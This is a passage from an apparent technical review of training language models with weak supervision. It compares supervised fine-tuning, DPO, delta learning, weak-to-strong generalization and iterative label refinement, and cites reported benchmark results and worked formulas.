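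Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) did best at translating both into and out of English. Direct preference optimization (DPO) alone did slightly worse than no further training, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved translation into English. CPO did worse when Xu and colleagues removed either the preference term or the SFT term from its loss, and DPO improved when they added the SFT term. These results support combining imitation with preference training more than replacing one with the other. Each chosen translation was the best of three candidates, so the examples to imitate weren't weak.

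Xu and colleagues also tried replacing the rejected translations with damaged copies of the chosen ones, made by deleting words at random and swapping neighbouring words. For translation out of English, CPO's gain over the untrained model shrank from 3.1 points to 0.5. The damaged copies were clearly worse than the chosen translations, but they contained mistakes that a good translation model probably rarely makes. In the linear theory, too, subtracting a rejected response helps most when it contains the student's own errors.

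The quality models that picked the training pairs also scored the results, which could favour CPO. As a check, four bilingual raters compared 400 Chinese-to-English translations from before and after CPO. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Pairs of wrong answers

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) sampled answers to questions with known solutions, discarded every correct answer and asked GPT-4o which of the remaining answers were less wrong. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers ranked this way for each of four tasks.

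The share of correct answers rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the remaining wrong answers became less wrong. Results varied widely by task. On shortest-path problems, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 29.2% in the best run on the model's own answers. On a commonsense task, accuracy stayed within about three points of the original 66.9%. On two other datasets, of medical and college science questions, training brought no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

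More accurate labels didn't reliably produce better models. In the best shortest-path run trained on the model's own answers, GPT-4o's labels were right about 65% of the time. When Yao and colleagues ordered the pairs by true path length instead, the trained model's accuracy was only 18.2%, possibly because this set included pairs with small differences, while the GPT-4o set kept only the 10% of pairs with the widest difference in score. The shortest-path test set had only about 38 questions, so differences between runs could also be partly due to chance.

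Correct answers still helped when they were available. On a task of filling in missing names in a network of facts, training on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, while training on pairs of wrong answers raised it to 62.7% at best.

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues didn't train any model by SFT on the less wrong answers, so the results show that DPO can learn from pairs in which neither answer is correct, but not that imitation would have failed on the same data. The results also depended heavily on the choice of loss. On the shortest-path task, SimPO ruined the model in all six set-ups and IPO, another relative of DPO, did so in four, though Yao and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings of either method.

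### Imitating weak responses and comparing them

Geng and colleagues compared SFT and DPO directly by training the same student on the same weak responses with each method. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many models answer the same prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers. They removed every response from models rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on user votes. For each prompt, they then paired the best remaining response with a lower-scoring one. They used the resulting dataset, UltraFeedback-Weak, to train two Llama 3 models.

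In a second test, the student, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the chosen responses itself. It and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts, always picking the most probable token. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. A control run swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

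| Student and training data | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback-Weak | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback-Weak | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

SFT lowered the average in all three cases and DPO raised it. On UltraFeedback-Weak, the 8B model scored 8.4 points higher after DPO than after SFT, but DPO improved on the original model by only 0.6 points. The other 7.8 points came from SFT lowering the model's score.

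Two instruction-following benchmarks account for more than half of the drop in the 8B model's scores after SFT. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 78.2 to 59.9. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to open-ended requests, it fell from 24.9 to 8.9. Scores for coding and general reasoning fell by less than a point. Imitation seems mainly to have replaced the student's way of responding with that of weaker models, and to have done less harm to its ability to solve problems.

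The responses in UltraFeedback-Weak were weak, but GPT-4, a much stronger model, ranked them, so probably few pairs were in the wrong order. The result shows that a student can learn from poor responses when the ranking is reliable, which is easier than learning from them when a weak supervisor has ranked them.

The second test needed no judge, because Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Training with the answers in that order raised the average by 0.4 points, and reversing them lowered it by 0.7, so the order clearly mattered. Half of the 0.4-point gain came from IFEval, and the general reasoning score fell by 1.3 points. The result also doesn't show that the order matters for every kind of data, since in Lee and colleagues' experiment with mathematics solutions, even a model trained to prefer incorrect answers improved slightly.

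It may seem odd that SFT on a model's own responses makes it worse. If the model sampled responses from its full distribution and trained on them, the average SFT step would be zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Here, however, the responses contained only the most probable token at each position. Training on them makes the model more confident in its first choices, whether right or wrong. Geng and colleagues similarly suggest that the model overfits to these outputs, which weakens its broader ability.

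### A test with section headings

Benchmark averages mix many skills, and nobody knows exactly how the responses in a pair differ. Geng and colleagues therefore ran a test that measured quality only by the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
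| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings in the model's output towards three. DPO with the same responses as the chosen ones raised it to 81, because each chosen response had one more heading than the rejected one. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses almost eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had little effect. This is the clearest evidence that DPO can learn from the difference between two responses and move the model further in that direction than either response.

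The experiment also shows that the pairs give little control over how many headings the model adds. After training, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Such a response scores very well by the experiment's definition of quality, but no reader would want it. The pairs trained the model to prefer three headings to two, but they contained no information about whether ten are better than nine.

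A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the model learns a reward of $c$ for each heading, so that the reward gap between three headings and two is also $c$. By the formula for the best possible model, each extra heading then multiplies a response's probability by $e^{c/\beta}$. Suppose also that in the reference model each extra heading makes a response less likely by a constant factor $q$. An average of 5.9 headings corresponds to $q = 5.9/6.9 \approx 0.855$. After training, the factor for one more heading is

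$$q\,e^{c/\beta}$$

Once this exceeds 1, longer lists of headings become more likely than shorter ones, and only the maximum response length limits them. With $\beta = 0.1$, that happens at a reward gap of just 0.016. The DPO loss keeps falling well beyond that point, so minimizing it pushes the model further. People often prefer a certain amount of detail, caution or politeness, and a model that learns only whether more or less is better can overshoot that amount.

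SFT didn't reproduce its targets exactly either. Training on data with nine headings produced almost 25 in the output. But its results at least kept the order of the targets, and training on either of the two targets below the model's starting level reduced the number of headings.

### Post-training without a strong teacher

Geng and colleagues next tried the idea on the full post-training recipe of Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models built on Llama 3. To make the original preference data, Tülu 3's developers collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, an 8B model that had already gone through SFT, but replaced all the responses. One small model wrote every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family wrote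 every rejected one, and no judge checked that the chosen responses were better.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 6.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 | 5.8 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the student started at 57.2. The best of the weak datasets matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 and Tülu 3's 4.44. Generating the responses took about 6% of the computation.

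However, the best pair is stronger than its average suggests. Qwen 2.5 3B matches the student overall but beats it on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 to the student's 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore come partly from moving towards better solutions, as in normal training on good data.

The weakest pair is a more convincing test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the chosen responses, scores below the student on nine of the 11 benchmarks, often by a wide margin, yet the student improved on eight of those nine after DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scores 66.2, and the student rose from 76.0 to 79.8. On IFEval, Qwen scores 44.2, and the student rose from 71.3 to 72.5. Many of these gains are small, but they are hard to explain as imitation of a better teacher.

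Ranking responses by the size of the model that wrote them worked about as well as using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based order on 80.5% of pairs in the best dataset. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the data with GPT-4o's preferences and trained again, the student averaged 62.9, slightly less than the 63.4 it had reached with size-based labels. Much of this difference came from AlpacaEval 2, which penalises long responses. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per response on that benchmark, probably because language-model judges tend to favour length.

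The recipe also worked on a student from another family, OLMo 2 7B, and with SimPO in place of DPO. The OLMo student's score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on its developers' own preference data. With SimPO, the Tülu student reached 62.4, a point less than with DPO. Yao and colleagues had seen collapses with SimPO, but Geng and colleagues did not, and they had searched over its learning rate and other settings. Nearly all of Geng and colleagues' evidence still comes from DPO. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3, so the students come from only two families of base models, none larger than 8B.

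The student did worse on safety tests after training. It resisted 90.1% of attempts to trick it into unsafe responses before training, but only 74.7% after training on the best weak dataset and 79.1% after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, resisting 57.6% of attempts compared with 71.1%. The chosen responses came from the 3B model, which was worse on this measure even though it was better on average.

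That explanation doesn't cover all the results. Llama 3.2 3B resists such attempts better than the 1B model, but training on that pair still lowered the student's resistance to 82.0%. Since the original data had a similar effect, Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are partly responsible.

### How large the gap must be

To find out which gaps help, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, in all 21 possible ways. In each pair's dataset, the larger model's response was the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the quality gap for a pair was the difference between the two models' average scores.

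The student's performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Its gap and that of the best weak dataset are both above 0.55 points, which may explain why the two datasets gave such similar results. The pair with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model fell below the trend. Geng and colleagues attribute this to Qwen 1.5B being the only chosen model much weaker than the student, so the quality of the chosen response still matters to some extent.

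Training on two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than it was before. Both datasets took their chosen responses from the 72B model. One took its rejected responses from the 32B model and the other from the 14B model. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected responses both fell, which is called likelihood displacement. The rejected responses, like the chosen ones, came from models much stronger than the student, and Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO taught the student to avoid good behaviour it had not yet learned. When the rejected responses come from the 0.5B model, most of the behaviour that DPO makes less likely is bad.

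They also trained the student with SFT on each Qwen model's responses. SFT improved the student only when the responses came from a stronger model, and the improvement grew with that model's strength. DPO improved the student however weak or strong the chosen responses were, and the student gained more from DPO with the 3B model's responses than from SFT with the 72B model's. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, making them better added little.

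The comparison favours DPO in two ways. First, for each chosen model, Geng and colleagues plotted only the best of the DPO runs with different rejected models. The 72B model could be paired with six rejected models, while SFT used its responses alone. More importantly, the student had already gone through SFT on responses written by people and by strong models such as GPT-4o, so it had little left to learn from more imitation, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. A model fresh from pretraining, which doesn't yet reliably answer questions, might gain a great deal from imitating even a 3B model. The Llama students in the earlier tests were also finished assistants, so all these results concern what to do with weak data after a first round of SFT. They don't show that preference training could replace that round.

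### Use in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work, used the idea in a larger project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models with 7B and 32B parameters. The "Think" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are trained with SFT, then DPO on pairs built according to delta learning, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks that include some with automatically checkable answers.

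By this stage the SFT model had already learned from many long reasoning examples. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered its scores, while DPO on the pairs raised them. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the pairs extended the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. Scores rose again during reinforcement learning, the last stage.

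This extends the finding to a larger student and to long chains of reasoning, but it isn't an independent replication, because Geng and Ivison also worked on Olmo 3. The scores of the finished models also don't isolate DPO's contribution. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B solves 78.1% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but its training also included an extended run of reinforcement learning.

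For the "Instruct" models, which answer without a written chain of reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues extended the same method to conversations with several turns. They also adjusted the lengths of the paired responses to encourage concise answers.

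## The case for imitation when comparisons are unreliable

The gains in those experiments came from pairs that were mostly in the right order. Ye and colleagues consider imitation the safer choice when comparisons are unreliable. They focus on tasks so hard that people make mistakes both when they write an answer and when they choose between two. On such tasks, they would use the comparisons to repair the demonstrations rather than to train the model with DPO.

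### How imitation can average out errors

Suppose that error-free answers to a prompt follow a distribution $p$, and that a share $e$ of the targets come from an error distribution $q$ instead. Since imitation fits the frequencies in its data, the best-fitting model is a mixture:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = (1 - e)\,p(y \mid x) + e\,q(y \mid x)$$

A model that samples from this mixture produces errors at the rate they occur in its data. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, produces an error only where that error is more probable than the correct answer. If there is one correct answer and the most common error has probability $q_{\max}$ under $q$, the correct answer remains the most probable as long as $1 - e > e\,q_{\max}$.

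The correct answer to the question about Mia's change is 44 dollars. Suppose 60% of the targets are right and the other 40% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 4%, so greedy decoding gives 44 every time. It would still give 44 if only 20% of the targets were right and the rest were spread evenly over twenty wrong answers.

Now suppose that 60% of the targets come from people who think 7 × 8 is 54. The mixture gives 46 a probability of 60% and 44 a probability of 40%, so greedy decoding is wrong every time and does worse than the data. Systematic errors can limit the student even when the supervisor's overall accuracy is high. If a supervisor is right on 80% of questions but always makes the same mistakes on the other 20%, a student that fits the data perfectly also gets 80%.

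*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for data from several experts. Sampling from the mixture can't beat the best expert, because the expected score is the average of the experts' scores. Sampling at a low temperature, which exaggerates differences in probability, can beat the best expert if the mixture's most probable answers are better than that expert's. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, standard sampling squares each probability and rescales, which raises the correct answer in the first example from 60% to 96%.

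Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on records of human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached about 1500 when they played at a temperature close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues connect to less diverse data. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the method works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

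Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct check of the formula. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) simulated three annotators who gave the right answer 90%, 10% and 10% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. Only 36.7% of the labels were right. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, each wrong option got about 21% of the labels, so the right one was still the most common. A Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters scored 61.4% after ordinary SFT on these labels and 71.6% after SFT on correct ones. On PIQA, which has only two options, the wrong one got 63.3% of the labels. The same model scored 26.3% with these labels and 77.8% with correct ones.

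One of their other tests doesn't fit the formula. They concentrated the errors on the option after the right one, and on OpenBookQA this wrong option received about 42% of the labels while the right one received 37%. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would choose the wrong option every time, but the trained model scored 57.8%. It had trained for only 200 steps, it probably already knew many of the answers, and "the letter after the right one" is an awkward rule to learn. The mixture describes the result of imitation after long enough training on enough data, and a model that stops earlier keeps some of what it knew before.

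Longer outputs show a similar pattern. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced 40% of the reference translations in a training set with unrelated sentences. Llama 2 7B's translation score fell only from 52.0 to 50.4, while the much weaker GPT-2's fell from 5.1 to 1.8. Reversing 40% of the labels in a task that classified reviews as positive or negative lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen2 0.5B from 94.4% to 57.7%. Scattered errors did hurt in a reading test, where replacing 40% of the answers with random ones lowered Llama 2's score from 85.7 to 73.9.

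### Students that surpass their supervisors and then copy them

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this kind of imitation a research topic of its own. They trained small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the same family on those labels. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

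$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same student after training on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers 0%.

In nearly every setting, students did better than their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. This somewhat supports the view that weak comparisons are harder to learn from than weak answers, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

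The students' advantage could shrink during training. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose at first, then started falling well before the student had seen all the data once. The student was therefore learning to predict the supervisor's errors, not memorising examples it had already seen. When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the best point, the students recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and 5 more on the preference task, but identifying that point required correct labels.

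A student improves less on its supervisor when it can predict the supervisor's errors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues built simple classifiers on a language model's internal features and gave the weak supervisors only some of the features available to the student. The student could then reproduce every error, and it ended up barely better than its supervisor. When they instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they made copying trivial by including the weak label in the prompt, and students recovered an average of 0.2% of the performance gap instead of about 20%.

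In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because a very capable model could be good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. Imitation would then teach it those mistakes.

How well imitation works also depends on what the student learned beforehand. In simulations for *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), students with a poor starting point never surpassed their supervisor. Students with a good starting point surpassed it quickly, then gradually fell back towards its level if training continued.

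### Losses that give doubtful targets less weight

The standard SFT loss makes this slide more likely because it pushes hardest on the target tokens that most contradict the model, with a push of $1 - p$ on a token with probability $p$. DPO has the same weakness with preference pairs, and several researchers have proposed corrected versions of its loss. Similar alternatives for imitation rely more on the model's existing knowledge.

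Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they disagree with the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, adding the term was slightly worse than plain imitation.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, replace the loss on each target token with

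$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the standard loss, $-\log p$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$. The size of its gradient with respect to the target token's raw score is $p^\alpha(1 - p)$. For a token with a probability of 1%, the gradient falls from 0.99 under the standard loss to about 0.01 with $\alpha = 1$. For a token with a probability of 50%, it only halves.

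The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task. The second column gives the approximate average probability that models assigned to the target tokens before training. In the puzzles, the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

| Task | Average target probability | Before training | Standard loss | Loss $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
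| Medical questions | 0.50 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Character-art puzzles | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller, specialised model, improved from 15.0 to 17.0 with the standard loss and to 32.8 with $1 - p$. Ignoring every target token with a probability below 20% worked almost as well, at 32.0. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B solved 35% after training with the standard loss and none after training with $1 - p$.

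These losses use low probability as a sign of error, but a correct token can also have low probability if the model hasn't yet learned what it needs to predict it. If the model has learned something false, the tokens that would correct it may have low probability too, so the new loss can preserve the misconception. The results also bear on the comparison with DPO, because when SFT made Geng and colleagues' student models worse, some of the harm may have come from the standard loss's heavy weight on low-probability tokens. A different imitation loss might have avoided part of that harm.

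A developer who knows which annotator supplied each label has another option. Ghiasvand and colleagues learn a reliability $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for each annotator $i$ while they train the model. They assume that the annotator gives the model's answer with probability $a_i$ and otherwise guesses among the $K$ options, so the loss for a label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\!\left(a_i\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - a_i}{K}\right)$$

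Differentiating this gives an ordinary SFT step multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{a_i\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{a_i\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + (1 - a_i)/K}$$

The weight is the probability, according to the model, that the annotator wasn't guessing. Suppose there are four options and the model gives a label a probability of 5%. The weight is then 0.44 if the annotator's reliability is 0.8, and 0.02 if it is 0.1.

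With this loss, the score on PIQA rose from 26.3% to 76.5%, close to the 77.8% reached by training on correct labels. The method also helped with real annotators. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, where they deliberately mixed very good and very bad annotators. With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model scored 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary SFT. The method made almost no difference when all the annotators were about equally good. The loss also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't apply directly to free text.

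*Trust Functions* (2026) selects individual labels instead. It trains small networks on a model's internal activations to predict which of a weak supervisor's labels are correct. One reason is that confidently wrong labels can do great damage when the test questions differ from the training questions.

### Weak supervisors for both stages

Most work so far tests imitation alone. Ye and colleagues asked what happens when a weak supervisor supplies the demonstrations for SFT and then the comparisons for DPO.

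They made both supervisors from the same small pretrained model. They trained one copy on correct demonstrations and had it write responses to new prompts, which became the flawed demonstrations. They trained another copy, the comparator, to choose the better of two responses. Each of its training pairs contained a correct demonstration and a worse response from a partly trained version of the first copy. The comparator then supplied the flawed comparisons.

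A larger model then went through SFT on the flawed demonstrations and several rounds of DPO. In each round it wrote two responses to every prompt and the comparator chose between them. The experiments covered three tasks:

- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, scored by the final answer. A 2B model supervised a 7B one, and a 7B model supervised a 70B one.
- BIRD asks for database queries, scored by running them. A 2B model supervised a 70B one.
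- SaferPaca mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse. A 2B model supervised a 7B one, and GPT-4o compared the results with reference answers.

In all four set-ups, the larger model did better than its supervisor after SFT on the supervisor's demonstrations. It still did much worse than the same model after SFT on correct demonstrations, so DPO had plenty of room to improve it. But DPO added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse. On GSM8K, the 7B model solved 35.9% of problems after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four.

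Ye and colleagues tested which flawed data were responsible by replacing the comparator on GSM8K with an oracle that checked responses against the known answers. DPO then improved both the model that had learned from flawed demonstrations and a model that had learned only from the correct demonstrations in that set. Flawed demonstrations therefore didn't prevent DPO from working when the comparisons were right.

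The comparator's task was harder than applying Geng and colleagues' rule of preferring the larger model's response, because it had to choose between two responses from the same model, which was larger than itself. Two such responses are often equally good, and when they differ, a smaller model may not be able to detect the difference.

### The dilemma over $\beta$

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to over-optimisation. With oracle comparisons on GSM8K, a small $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, gave large improvements. With the weak comparator, a small $\beta$ made the model worse because it moved far in response to wrong comparisons. A large $\beta$ prevented this but also held the model close to its starting point, so it kept the errors it had learned from the demonstrations. Only a narrow range of intermediate values gave any improvement.

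An invented example shows how both problems can arise. Suppose that after SFT a model answers correctly 40% of the time and makes ordinary mistakes 59% of the time. In the remaining 1% it writes wrong answers that look especially convincing. The comparator's choices correspond to a reward of 0 for an ordinary mistake, 1 for a correct answer and 2 for a convincing wrong one. By the Bradley–Terry model, it prefers a correct answer to an ordinary mistake 73% of the time, but it also prefers a convincing wrong answer to a correct one 73% of the time. A better comparator would give both kinds of wrong answer a reward of 0. The formula for the best possible model, which multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, then gives these shares of correct answers:

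| $\beta$ | Weak comparator | Better comparator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 62% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

The smallest $\beta$ is best with the better comparator, but with the weak one, the share of correct answers rises and then collapses as $\beta$ decreases. This happens because convincing wrong answers start out rare but gain the most from each reduction. A developer without correct answers to test on wouldn't see the collapse, because the comparator's average reward keeps rising.

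DPO can also move a model too far from the reference when the comparisons come from humans. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found on HH-RLHF that as the model moved further from the reference, it steadily got better at predicting which response people had preferred in pairs it hadn't trained on, but its own responses improved at first and then got worse. At small distances from the reference, DPO did better than a reinforcement learning method tested on the same data, so the problem was how far the model moved.

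### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues propose a method they call iterative label refinement, which uses the comparator's choices to change the training data. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write a new response to every prompt in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the comparator to choose between the original demonstration and the new response.
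4. Where the new response wins, put it in place of the original, but replace at most 15% of the demonstrations in one round.
5. Train a new model by SFT on the updated data.

The swap in the second step matters because a model trained on a flawed demonstration may repeat its errors. The limit in the fourth step keeps the process stable. With a limit of 5%, the demonstrations improved too slowly, and with limits above 15%, performance fluctuated more.

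A wrong comparison does less harm here than in DPO because it puts one wrong target into the dataset, and imitation can tolerate some wrong targets if they are scattered. The method also avoids the dilemma over $\beta$, since each round trains a new model on the updated data without tying it to the previous model.

An unreliable comparator can still improve the data. Suppose 350 of 1,000 demonstrations are correct, and a new response to each prompt has a 40% chance of being correct, independently of the original. When only one of the two is correct, the comparator picks it 65% of the time; otherwise it picks at random. It will pick the new response for about 508 prompts. Replacing the demonstrations for a random 150 of these prompts corrects about 50 and makes about 22 correct ones wrong, so the number of correct demonstrations rises from 350 to about 378.

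In this example, even replacing 150 demonstrations without any comparison would help slightly, because the new responses are a little better on average. But when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without comparing them, performance fell on every task, so the comparisons were necessary even though they were unreliable. They suspect the cause was model collapse, the gradual loss of quality that can occur when models train on unfiltered output from other models.

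Label refinement beat DPO in all four set-ups. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that the 7B model solved after each round. The third row shows a version of DPO that, like label refinement, used comparisons between a demonstration and a response from the model. For the last row, two models trained on separate halves of the data generated the responses for DPO.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
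|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, demonstration against response | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| DPO, responses from two models | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 33.4 |

Three other losses, two of them designed for noisy comparisons, finished between 33.9% and 35.3%. Label refinement improved the result by only under two points between the first and fourth rounds, but DPO lost about as much over the same rounds.

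Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people in place of the small models. Workers with limited time wrote 1,000 demonstrations for a 70B model by answering general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Workers had about 30 seconds to compare each pair and could not look anything up. Over two rounds, label refinement improved on the initial SFT model and again did better than DPO. Ye and colleagues gave DPO a fair chance by trying several values of $\beta$ and several ways of dropping comparisons in which the workers had little confidence. However, the test covers only one dataset and one model.

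Label refinement also depends on comparisons, so Ye and colleagues disagree with Geng and colleagues partly about how to use them. The third row of the table is the most direct evidence, because the same kind of comparison improved the model when used to choose which targets to keep but not when used as DPO's training signal. Label refinement takes more computation, as every round trains two models on half of the data as well as the final one. When the demonstrations and the comparisons are reliable, Ye and colleagues consider label refinement unnecessary because DPO already works well.

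When both answers in a pair are wrong, label refinement can at best replace the wrong target with a less wrong one for the model to imitate. Under the delta learning hypothesis, DPO could use the difference between the two answers to train the model to do better than either, provided that the comparator ranks them correctly.

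## The case that the quality of the chosen response decides the result

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO learns mainly from the chosen response, much as imitation does, so they expect little from pairs of weak responses even when the comparisons are reliable. They support this with a formula for the model that DPO converges to, a theorem about a form of DPO that is nearly the same as SFT, and experiments that vary the chosen and rejected responses separately.

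### The model that minimises the DPO loss

Suppose that for a given prompt the chosen responses come from a distribution $p_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $p_l$. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data prefer $a$ to $b$ in proportion to $p_w(a)\,p_l(b)$, and $b$ to $a$ in proportion to $p_w(b)\,p_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the reward gap between $a$ and $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers. This holds for every pair if the implicit reward of each response is $\log\,(p_w/p_l)$ plus a constant, so the best model is

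$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Unlike the original derivation of DPO, this one doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Pan and colleagues conclude that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $p_w$, so the student ends up exactly as good as the source of the chosen responses. They also conclude that two sources of rejected responses can differ greatly without affecting the result, as long as they differ only in responses that the chosen source almost never produces. Training makes those responses unlikely in either case.

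The first conclusion depends on where the rejected responses come from. The student in the earlier example checks its arithmetic in 70% of its answers. If the chosen responses come from a model that checks in 50% of its answers and the rejected ones from a model that checks in 25%, checking is twice as common in the chosen responses and not checking is two-thirds as common. The formula therefore multiplies the student's odds of checking by $3^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the student's rate rises from 70% to 87.5%, well above that of both models. With $\beta = 0.1$, it checks almost every time.

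If the rejected responses are instead the student's own answers from before training, the student falls to 50%, the level of the chosen source, with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.05%, because training pushes it away from its own better answers ten times as strongly. So when the student supplies the rejected responses, the chosen ones must be better than the student's own for the student to improve. When a weaker model supplies them, the chosen responses need only be better than that model's under the formula, which agrees with the delta learning hypothesis.

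Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. Their proof assumes that training can adjust the score of each response independently. In a neural network, all responses depend on the same parameters, so training on some responses changes the probabilities of others. Geng and colleagues trained a student model to prefer three section headings to two, and it ended up writing 81 headings, although the data contained no such response.

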